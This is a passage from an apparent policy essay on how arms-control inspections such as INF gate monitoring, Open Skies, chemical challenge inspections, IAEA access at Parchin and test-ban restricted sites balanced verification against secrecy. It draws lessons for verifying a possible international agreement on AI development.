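With only eight openings a year, inspectors could easily miss a single banned missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 missiles leave the factory in a year and one of them is a banned SS-20. The chance that eight random openings include it is 8/50, or 16 per cent. If five of the 50 are banned, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 60 per cent. The openings might therefore deter a host from smuggling out a whole arsenal.

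For this reason the Americans wanted to X-ray every canister by passing its railway wagon through a machine called CargoScan. The machine was well behind schedule when the Americans declared it ready in February 1990, and the Soviets disagreed. They raised concerns about tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at Votkinsk, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about what design details the image might reveal.

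On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured the canister and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused to move it into the machine. By agreement, the wagon went into a building in the American compound and stayed under constant watch for more than a week while the two governments argued. According to Lifflander, the guards put their weapons on the floor and the Americans threw a football around. The factory faced fines for late delivery, and the Soviets asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 due so far.

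On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the wagon was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, objected that this denied the United States its treaty right to make an image, and asked them to open the canister instead. The Soviets opened it, and Lifflander and the others shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated a permitted SS-25. The wagon left without a scan, and two more followed the same day after only a manual inspection.

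The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of March, according to the inspection agency's history at FAS.

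Lifflander wrote that the Americans classed the affair as an "ambiguity", which left both governments room to settle it without a finding of guilt. Lifflander was writing 25 years later and wanted to celebrate cooperation, so the friendly tone may be somewhat exaggerated, but the agency's history describes much the same events. The affair also shows why a second way to check is useful. When the machine was in dispute, inspectors got an answer about that missile by opening the canister, though they got none about the two that followed.

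### Open Skies: limiting the camera

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow rejected the idea as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It came into force in 2002, and its members then made more than 1,500 flights under it.

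A host could not close any territory to Open Skies flights. It could restrict or change a flight only for weather or safety, as Davis (2021) explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, and other members had to accept 12 or fewer. A state could not make more flights than it accepted, and no single state could request more than half of another's quota.

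For an Open Skies flight, the observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice, submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off, and finish within 96 hours of arriving, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Observers and hosts could fly in the same aircraft, a feature that researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) called unique.

The treaty protected secrets by limiting the sensors. It allowed four types and capped the detail each could capture at 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infra-red scanners and 3 metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 dots, enough to recognise it. In the radar image it covers about two dots, so an analyst would see that something was there but could hardly say what. Both images are too coarse to show the details of the tank's equipment.

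The host received a copy of everything the observers recorded, and any other member could buy one, which helped countries without satellites. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) cites another benefit, that the pictures were tamper-proof evidence all members could use. A satellite photograph from one government might persuade its allies, but other countries can suspect that it has been altered.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the two withdrawals

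Russia restricted flights without formally closing any territory. In 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres in total, arguing that a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. Other members replied that the limit broke the treaty and left part of the region unobserved. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 kilometres by Estonia, Lithuania and the United States. Russia's motives for relaxing the limit are unclear, but its ability to do so makes the safety argument less convincing.

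The Open Skies Treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a country that has not joined. From 2010, Russia applied this rule along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. The United States and others regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a member, so they considered the strip open to flights. Observers who accepted the closure would have seemed to accept Russia's position that the regions were independent.

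Reciprocity worked badly under the Open Skies Treaty. Georgia banned Russian flights from 2012. In 2017 the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrew overnight accommodation at two air bases, and Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields American aircraft could use. In 2018 the Georgian dispute prevented agreement on the year's quotas, so no regular flights took place. Unlike the commanders of 1962, neither side tried to trade away its restrictions quickly.

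The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November. According to Davis, no other member thought the violations were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Because the United States had excellent satellites, it could do without the flights more easily than most of its allies.

After the United States withdrew, Russia objected that NATO members could still photograph its territory and might pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow demanded legally binding promises that the remaining members would not share data with the United States and would allow flights over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European members rejected its deadline in December 2020 but were willing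 to keep talking. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December.

Sharing data had made the treaty useful to small states, but it also meant that when one large member left, the balance shifted against the other. An AI agreement that let several governments see the same inspection results would have to settle what happens to those results when a government leaves.

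### Which limit suits which question?

| Limit on access | Main example | Question it suits | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close some places | Stockholm and Vienna Documents | Is a large exercise under way here? | Anything that fits inside a closed site |
| Watch only the exit | INF portal monitoring | Has a banned missile left this factory? | Work that never leaves, or happens elsewhere |
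| Limit the sensor | Open Skies | Where are the tanks, ships and aircraft? | Anything under a roof |

Closing some places to inspectors worked best when the prohibited activity was too big to hide in them, as a division on exercise is too big to hide in a barracks. Watching only the factory exit protected the most secrets, since inspectors saw nothing of how the Soviets built a missile, but it depended on the product being bulky. Limiting what sensors could record avoided arguments over which places to close, at least in principle, and gave inspectors a broad view of a country with little detail about any one site.

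The second approach would suit an AI data centre in one respect, because chips arrive in heavy racks on lorries and monitors at a gate could count them. But the monitors would not notice model weights leaving over a cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. An aircraft with an Open Skies camera would add little to what satellites already show.

Little of this system still operates between Russia and the United States in 2026. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation. The current Vienna rules are in the *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), issued by the OSCE, the successor to the CSCE. According to the OSCE, its members intended to reissue the document at least every five years, but they have not done so since 2011. Open Skies continues among the 32 states that remained after Russia left,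 but they can no longer use it to fly over Russian or American territory.

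## How do chemical, nuclear and test-ban inspections protect secrets?

The European treaties limited tanks, aircraft and missiles, which are so big that rules based on the size of a doorway or canister could keep inspectors away from most secrets. Chemical weapons are harder to check because a state can make nerve agent in a room much like a pesticide laboratory. Inspectors have to enter such rooms, and the host has a legitimate interest in protecting whatever else is there.

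Three agreements of the 1990s protect secrets through managed access: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widened the inspection powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under all three, the host may hide things but must still help answer the inspectors' question. The agreements differ in how long the host has to prepare, how much it may close off, and who makes the final decision.

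### A chemical challenge inspection, step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects sites that members of the convention have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The convention's rules for this, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set out a timetable:

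1. Request. The requesting state describes its concern and the information behind it. It can hold back the exact location for a while, but the host must learn it at least 12 hours before the team lands.
2. Perimeter. The requesting state draws a line around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. A host that objects has 24 hours from the landing to propose another line, which must enclose the whole of the first. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours there, the host's line stands.
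3. Exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep their own traffic logs, photograph and film the exits, and may examine departing vehicles under managed access. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the line.
4. Negotiation. The host briefs the team, hands over a map and points out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The team writes a plan, and the two sides negotiate which places it will enter and what it will do there.
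5. Entry. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

The 108 hours consist of 36 for travel to the site and 72 for negotiating the perimeter. With the 12 hours' notice, a host could know the location for five days before inspectors enter. The wait is much shorter at most declared plants, with up to 24 hours to reach the perimeter and up to three for the briefing. The delay is therefore longest at undeclared sites, where a challenge inspection would matter most.

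Exit monitoring makes this delay more tolerable. The host can argue about the perimeter for three days, but the inspectors' cameras would catch a lorry full of shells leaving the site. However, inspectors may not search people or personal passenger cars on their way out. This gap is small for chemical weapons, which are bulky and tend to leave traces in drains and on walls. Exit monitoring would help less at an AI laboratory, because somebody could delete the evidence without taking anything out.

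No citizen of the requesting or the inspected state may serve on the inspection team, which reduces the risk of spying charges like those that damaged the UN inspections in Iraq. The requesting state may send an observer, who can talk to its embassy throughout and make recommendations to the team. But the inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees, so the requesting state has to rely largely on what the team sees.

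### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

The rules list protective steps that a host may take inside the perimeter:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present
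- let inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings, or of the rooms inside a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some parts of the site

Under random selective access, inspectors choose a set number of rooms to enter. The host can't steer them away from a particular room, yet most of the building stays closed. As with the eight canisters a year that inspectors could open at Votkinsk, they are likely to find forbidden work if it is spread over many rooms, but likely to miss it if it fits into a single cupboard. Random selection also fails if the host can move things between the choice and the visit, so inspectors need to go straight to the chosen rooms or watch the corridors.

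A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to offer another way of clearing up the suspicion. It must try to show that each object it covers and each room it closes has nothing to do with the alleged violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a breach of the convention.

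"Reasonable effort" is a vague standard, and inspectors can't force their way into a room. But their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough for them to do their job. A host that closes a room and offers nothing in exchange keeps its secret, but every other member of the OPCW's executive council will read about the refusal in the report.

### Why has nobody used it?

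No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Greengarden (2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW still trains for such inspections. Its members told it in 2003 to stay ready, and it was still reporting on its readiness in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

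One explanation for why the procedure has gone unused is that it deters cheating. States that might have cheated at an undeclared site know that inspectors could go there, so they don't cheat, and nobody needs to request an inspection.

The other explanations concern the state requesting the inspection, which would be making a public accusation that inspectors might fail to confirm. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure of a violation but thinks inspectors would find proof of a real violation only half the time, because the host has five days to clean up. The inspection then has a 40 per cent chance of vindicating the accuser and a 60 per cent chance of helping the accused. The accuser would also reveal something about its intelligence sources and invite a request to inspect its own sites in return. The executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, though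 only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Quiet consultations carry none of these risks, and governments may simply have preferred them.

Syria is the best evidence against relying on deterrence alone. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. Other governments soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete, but none requested a challenge inspection in the decade that followed. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some of these weapons had presumably been there all along, so in this case the possibility of a challenge inspection did not prevent the violation.

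The searches that did find weapons depended on Syria's consent, and they were slow. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed one visit in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's security. According to the OPCW (2026), the visit took place at a military base on 27 January 2026, and the organisation had asked the authorities to leave the undeclared items in place until then. Giving a host months of warning is safe when it wants the inspectors to find something.

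Some proposals for AI also rely on challenge inspections, including the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which lists them among the ways to find hidden AI chips. The chemical case suggests that governments may not use a right to demand inspections if they must stake their reputation on each demand. Regular inspections that need no justification, or a quota that each side expects the other to use up, would avoid this.

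### Two hours' notice at a nuclear site

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its older agreements focused on material that states had declared. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol to help it find what states had not declared. The protocol was in force in 144 states by the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), which reproduces the protocol's model text.

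The International Atomic Energy Agency must normally give a state 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons and what it plans to do. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can visit any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send escorts, as long as they don't delay the inspectors. If the agency has found an inconsistency, it must usually let the state explain before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

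With two hours' notice, a state can lock away documents but can rarely dismantle a laboratory. In return for such quick access, the agency accepts limits on its inspections. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it can visit only for purposes the protocol names. At a place with no declared nuclear connection, inspectors start by taking environmental samples, such as soil or dust wiped from a surface. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't admit them there must try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

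Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access for safety and physical protection, to protect commercial secrets, or to withhold information that would help others build nuclear weapons. Withholding weapons-related information protects the rest of the world as well as the host, since an inspector who learned how to build a good centrifuge could take that knowledge anywhere. Model weights and some training methods raise a similar problem, because a leak through an inspector could spread the capability the agreement was meant to contain.

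The article then limits this right by saying that the arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is needed "to provide credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities" at that location. The state may announce in advance where it expects to ask for managed access, so that both sides can agree on what to cover and which routes inspectors will take before there is a dispute. This wording favours inspectors more than the chemical rules do, because it bars protections that would leave the inspectors' question unanswered, whereas a chemical host only has to make a reasonable effort to answer it.

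The nuclear powers did not accept the same limit for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to open their programmes to inspectors, and the American version of the protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. The United States also keeps the right to decide when and where managed access applies (NTI, 2021). The states with the broadest exclusions thus include the United States and China, the most likely parties to an AI agreement.

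### Parchin: three and a half years' notice

In February 2012, the IAEA asked to visit Parchin, a military complex in Iran, because it suspected that one of the buildings had held a large steel cylinder for testing the high explosives of a nuclear weapon. Iran had signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but had never brought it into force, so the agency could not rely on the 24-hour rule and had to negotiate access. Its inspectors first saw inside the building in September 2015.

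According to the IAEA's final assessment (2015), commercial satellite images taken in between showed that someone had covered the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, five other buildings or structures nearby disappeared, and machines scraped the ground over a wide area.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was allowed to look around Iran's Parchin site and obtain environmental samples, but Iranians wiped the surfaces themselves. In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Yukiya Amano (2015) said that the agency had sometimes let states help in this way and could vouch for the samples. Its precautions included video and still cameras, satellite positioning and prior agreement on the sampling points, according to the Juneau Empire's *UN agency*. An Iranian spokesman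 said that no IAEA experts had been physically present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* similarly describes inspectors directing the sampling from elsewhere.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, objected that he knew of no other country suspected of weapons work that had collected its own samples. His objection is reasonable, because someone watching a video can see that a person wiped the right wall but can less easily tell whether the cloth was clean or pressed firmly.

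Still, the samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratory found no trace of the compounds that such storage should have left. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. American officials later said the particles probably came from past weapons work, according to FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank that opposed the nuclear deal with Iran. If Iran had been able to fake the samples at will, it would probably have produced some that fitted its story.

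The delay probably did more damage than the choice of who took the swipe samples. When Amano and a deputy walked through the building on 20 September, they saw recent renovation and no cylinder. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It also concluded that the works since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there, and it could no longer establish what had happened.

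Managed access went better at Gchine, an Iranian uranium mine that inspectors visited in 2014. The agency found the activities there consistent with Iran's declarations, and judged that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. Inspectors at Gchine were assessing how much the mine had produced, which is hard to disguise with cosmetic changes such as repainting. At Parchin they were looking for traces of something that had possibly been gone for a decade, and more of those traces disappeared with each month of argument.

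### A cap on what the host may close

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because several required states have not ratified it, so inspectors have only rehearsed its inspections. But its rules on closed areas are the most exact of the three inspection regimes, and the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation in Vienna preparing to apply the treaty, gives specific numbers for them.

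An inspection would follow a suspicious event, such as a tremor that looked like an underground test. The inspection area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and stretch no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. Up to 40 people may search it for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. They begin with cameras, radiation detectors, samples and sensors that detect aftershocks. They need further approval from the treaty's executive council before surveying underground with radar, and again before drilling.

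Inside the area, the host can declare restricted-access sites under these conditions:

- Each site covers at most 4 square kilometres.
- All of them together cover at most 50 square kilometres.
- At least 20 metres separate each site from the next.
- Each has a clear boundary that inspectors can reach. They may place equipment right up to it and look from it at any open ground inside.
- The host must show the team a site's boundaries by the time the team seeks access to that location.

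The host can therefore close 5 per cent of a full-size inspection area. Soviet commanders in East Germany usually closed between a quarter and a third of the land. The cap on each site matters as well as the total. If the host could close all 50 square kilometres as a single circle, its centre would be 4 kilometres from the nearest inspector. Capping each site at 4 square kilometres keeps every point within 1.1 kilometres of the boundary, whatever the site's shape. At that distance, sensors at the edge have a fair chance of detecting aftershocks or radioactive gas from a blast. The 20-metre gaps between sites prevent the host from joining a dozen of them into one.

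If a host may close whatever it considers sensitive, without further conditions, it can close every place that inspectors ask about, and nobody can tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one. To show that the host abused its right, the inspectors would have to prove what is in the closed area, which they can't do without entering it. The Stockholm rules of 1986 asked hosts to keep closed areas as few and as small as possible, but two governments can disagree about what is possible.

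With a cap on the total closed area, anybody can check compliance by measuring the closures on a map. A host that closes 60 square kilometres has broken the rule whether or not it is hiding anything. The cap also limits obstruction, because a host with real secrets in a dozen places has no closures to spare for it. And the inspecting side knows before signing how much it will not see, so it can decide whether the rest is enough.

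The caps are fixed areas rather than shares of the inspection area, so if the requesting state marks out only 100 square kilometres, the host may close half of it. In an AI data centre, everything of interest may fit into a few hectares, so a cap in square kilometres would not limit what the host could close. Negotiators would have to cap something else, such as racks, rooms or hours.

A host can also wait until the inspectors approach before it draws an exclusion zone over the exact spot they want to inspect. The treaty deals with this by making the exclusion conditional. If the team credibly shows that it can't do its work from outside, the host must let some members in for specific tasks, after covering whatever is irrelevant to the inspection. The team has a weaker right to enter buildings. It must make a similar case, and the host may still refuse in exceptional cases if it has a reasonable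 justification. The host also makes the final decision on all access, though it must take its obligations into account and try to answer the inspectors' questions by other means.

The treaty protects secrets outside the closed sites too. The host may limit radiation measurements to checking whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present, and may keep any photograph that shows a sensitive place unrelated to the inspection. It can reject a proposed inspector in advance without giving a reason. But once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team, so it can't use objections to delay the start.

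### Measuring a secret without seeing it

Covers and closed rooms can protect secrets that are separate from the evidence inspectors need. Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because the evidence itself is secret. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, inspectors could measure the gamma radiation from its plutonium, but a detailed reading would also reveal facts about the material and perhaps the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states build weapons, so they could not show such a reading to inspectors from most countries.

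Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working together on this problem in 2007. They built an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows inspectors only whether the object passed. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from a closed container. Electronics compared them with an agreed pattern, without showing the reading to either side, and turned on a green light for a match or a red light for no match.

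Britain and Norway tested a prototype in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and British experts playing the visitors, so no real warhead was needed. Cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium because it emits gamma rays at two well-known energies, which gave the electronics a clear pattern to detect. A later version checked whether plutonium had a low enough proportion of the isotope plutonium-240 to be weapons grade.

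A green light therefore indicates only that the container holds plutonium of a certain quality, not that it holds a warhead. To follow a weapon from its bunker to its dismantling, inspectors also need seals and an unbroken record of where the container has been.

The question must also stay fixed. Even if the device showed only a coloured light, inspectors who could change the limit and measure again would halve the range of possible values with each answer. After ten answers, they would know the secret number to within about a thousandth of the original range.

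Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that the device will store or transmit the reading, so it will not accept one that the visitors built in private, and will not let them take one home once it has measured a warhead. The visitors fear that a device built by the host will show a green light whatever it measures, so they have good reason to reject one that the host supplies alone.

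Britain and Norway therefore designed their device jointly, from parts that both could examine. Random selection can add protection. For example, the host could build ten supposedly identical devices, and the visitors could pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home, unused, to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10 per cent chance that the visitors will pick it for the measurement. If the host has rigged two or more, the visitors are certain to take at least one of them home.

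This assumes that the visitors would recognise a rigged device when they took it apart. That is plausible for a simple circuit but much less so for a modern processor with billions of transistors, so such devices should be kept simple. Proposals to build monitoring into AI chips face the same difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find, and cites the IAEA's approach as the model.

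## When has fear of spying wrecked inspections?

Covers, closed rooms and information barriers help only if the host believes they work. A host that doubts them may refuse inspectors altogether, even if it has kept every promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that rivals keep racing to arm because a visitor who can see everything relevant to an arms agreement will also see things that would help in a war. Arms races are expensive, so both sides would do better to settle on terms that reflect the likely result and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government could end that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

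### The two conditions

In this model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it. More access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also gives the watching state information it could use to attack, organise a coup or win an arms race.

A simplified version needs two inequalities. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a violation in time.

Transparency: t × L ≥ (1 − t) × G

Here G is what the host gains if it cheats undetected, and L is what it loses if inspectors catch it. On average, the host must not gain from cheating.

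Security: E(t) ≤ D

The inspecting state could gain E(t) by exploiting what its inspectors learned, and E(t) grows with access. The state gains D by keeping the agreement. If E(t) is larger than D, the inspecting state will be tempted to break the agreement and use the information, and a host that foresees this won't let the inspectors in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 30 and L is 20. Inspectors then need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. Suppose also that E(t) is 50t and D is 40, so the host can safely allow access that gives inspectors up to an 80 per cent chance. A chance between 60 and 80 per cent suits both sides.

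If the inspected workshop is moved onto an air base, every visit also reveals something about the air defences, and E(t) rises to 100t. The host can then allow at most 40 per cent access, but the other side still needs 60. No level of access satisfies both sides, so an honest host will refuse inspection just as a dishonest one would.

There are two ways to avoid this. If satellites alone give a 60 per cent chance of detection, nobody has to enter the base. Or the host can cover the air defences to bring E(t) back down, which is the purpose of managed access.

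In the full model, the host can also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, but the result has the same form. The least access that reassures one side must be no more than the most that is safe for the other. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that this still holds when both sides can arm.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a violation at once and could respond as quickly as it could have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This assumes that perfect monitoring is achievable, which is more plausible for missile factories than for bacterial cultures.

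The trade-off is worse when the banned item is small, quick to make or easy to pass off as something else, and when it sits next to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a possible ban on producing nuclear bomb material with one on turning that material into bombs. The plants that produce the material are large and few, so inspectors know where to go. But a state could build the bombs at any of many military bases and pass the work off as ordinary explosives tests, so inspectors would need free access to all of them.

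We can't directly measure how severe the trade-off is, so we risk circular reasoning if we treat every failed negotiation as proof that it was severe. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by looking at what officials themselves said about the trade-off. For instance, a 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets.

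The INF Treaty is the most useful case because the trade-off between inspection and secrecy eased and an agreement followed. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. Negotiators then narrowed the demand to the kind of gate monitoring used at Votkinsk. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing if inspectors found it but wouldn't help an enemy in a war.

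That last change was as much political as technical, and a new leadership in Moscow might have wanted a treaty anyway. Vaynman's 2026 book gives such changes more weight. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, the book argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

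In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They classify 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform on two scales. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

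| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

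Space weapons show how a technology can move into the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the late 1970s, when the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans said the Shuttle would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions would disclose too much, and the talks failed.

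The authors classified the technologies themselves, and a different reader might place some of them elsewhere. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but they left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they didn't test whether a limit on AI chips would work.

### The test ban of 1963: three inspections or seven?

An underground nuclear test can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for about 20 visits a year. By February 1963 they had lowered their request to seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

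In April, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces their letter. The department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev withdrew his offer entirely on 15 July. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

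Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew an earlier offer of three inspections, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Khrushchev's memoirs, in which he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The British Admiralty had opposed arms inspections in 1932 for much the same reason, because visitors would have found how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Soviet suspicion had some basis, since in early 1959 President Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers".

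It is less clear that fear of spying explains the gap between three and seven visits. American officials had arrived at 20 visits by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If that number is right and inspectors picked at random, seven visits would give a 7 per cent chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits a 3 per cent chance. The chances of catching at least one of five tests would be about 30 and 14 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors. Even so, neither number separates an adequate system from a useless one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore treats both as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept.

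Several other things stood in the way:

- Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean said the figure had been eight to ten.
- The Soviets wanted to settle the number first and the procedures later. The Americans and British wanted the reverse, and ten private meetings in January 1963 failed to resolve it, as another U.S. State Department note describes.
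- The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing. According to Burr and Montford, their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate.

The United States had already offered much of a bounded arrangement. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to the site and would confine inspectors to a limited area once there. If a tremor occurred near a sensitive defence installation, he thought the two sides could work something out. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly went further and proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. This averages just over four a year, but inspectors could have saved visits for a year in which something looked wrong.

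A few escorted visits to a small area would have revealed little to the West about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. If the two sides had agreed on the defence sites in advance, Khrushchev might have accepted four or five inspections a year, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. But better protection for Soviet secrets would not have won over the Joint Chiefs, who objected to the test ban itself as well as to the inspections.

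### Russian laboratories and American drug companies

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had prohibited such work since 1975. Under pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit four institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in these and all later visits, recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the two sides spent so long negotiating the terms that the institutes had time to clean up. At one institute, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

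In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site, at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. Visitors gave 24 hours' notice. Russia wanted to make visits too, and its visitors went to private companies because the agreement covered non-military sites.

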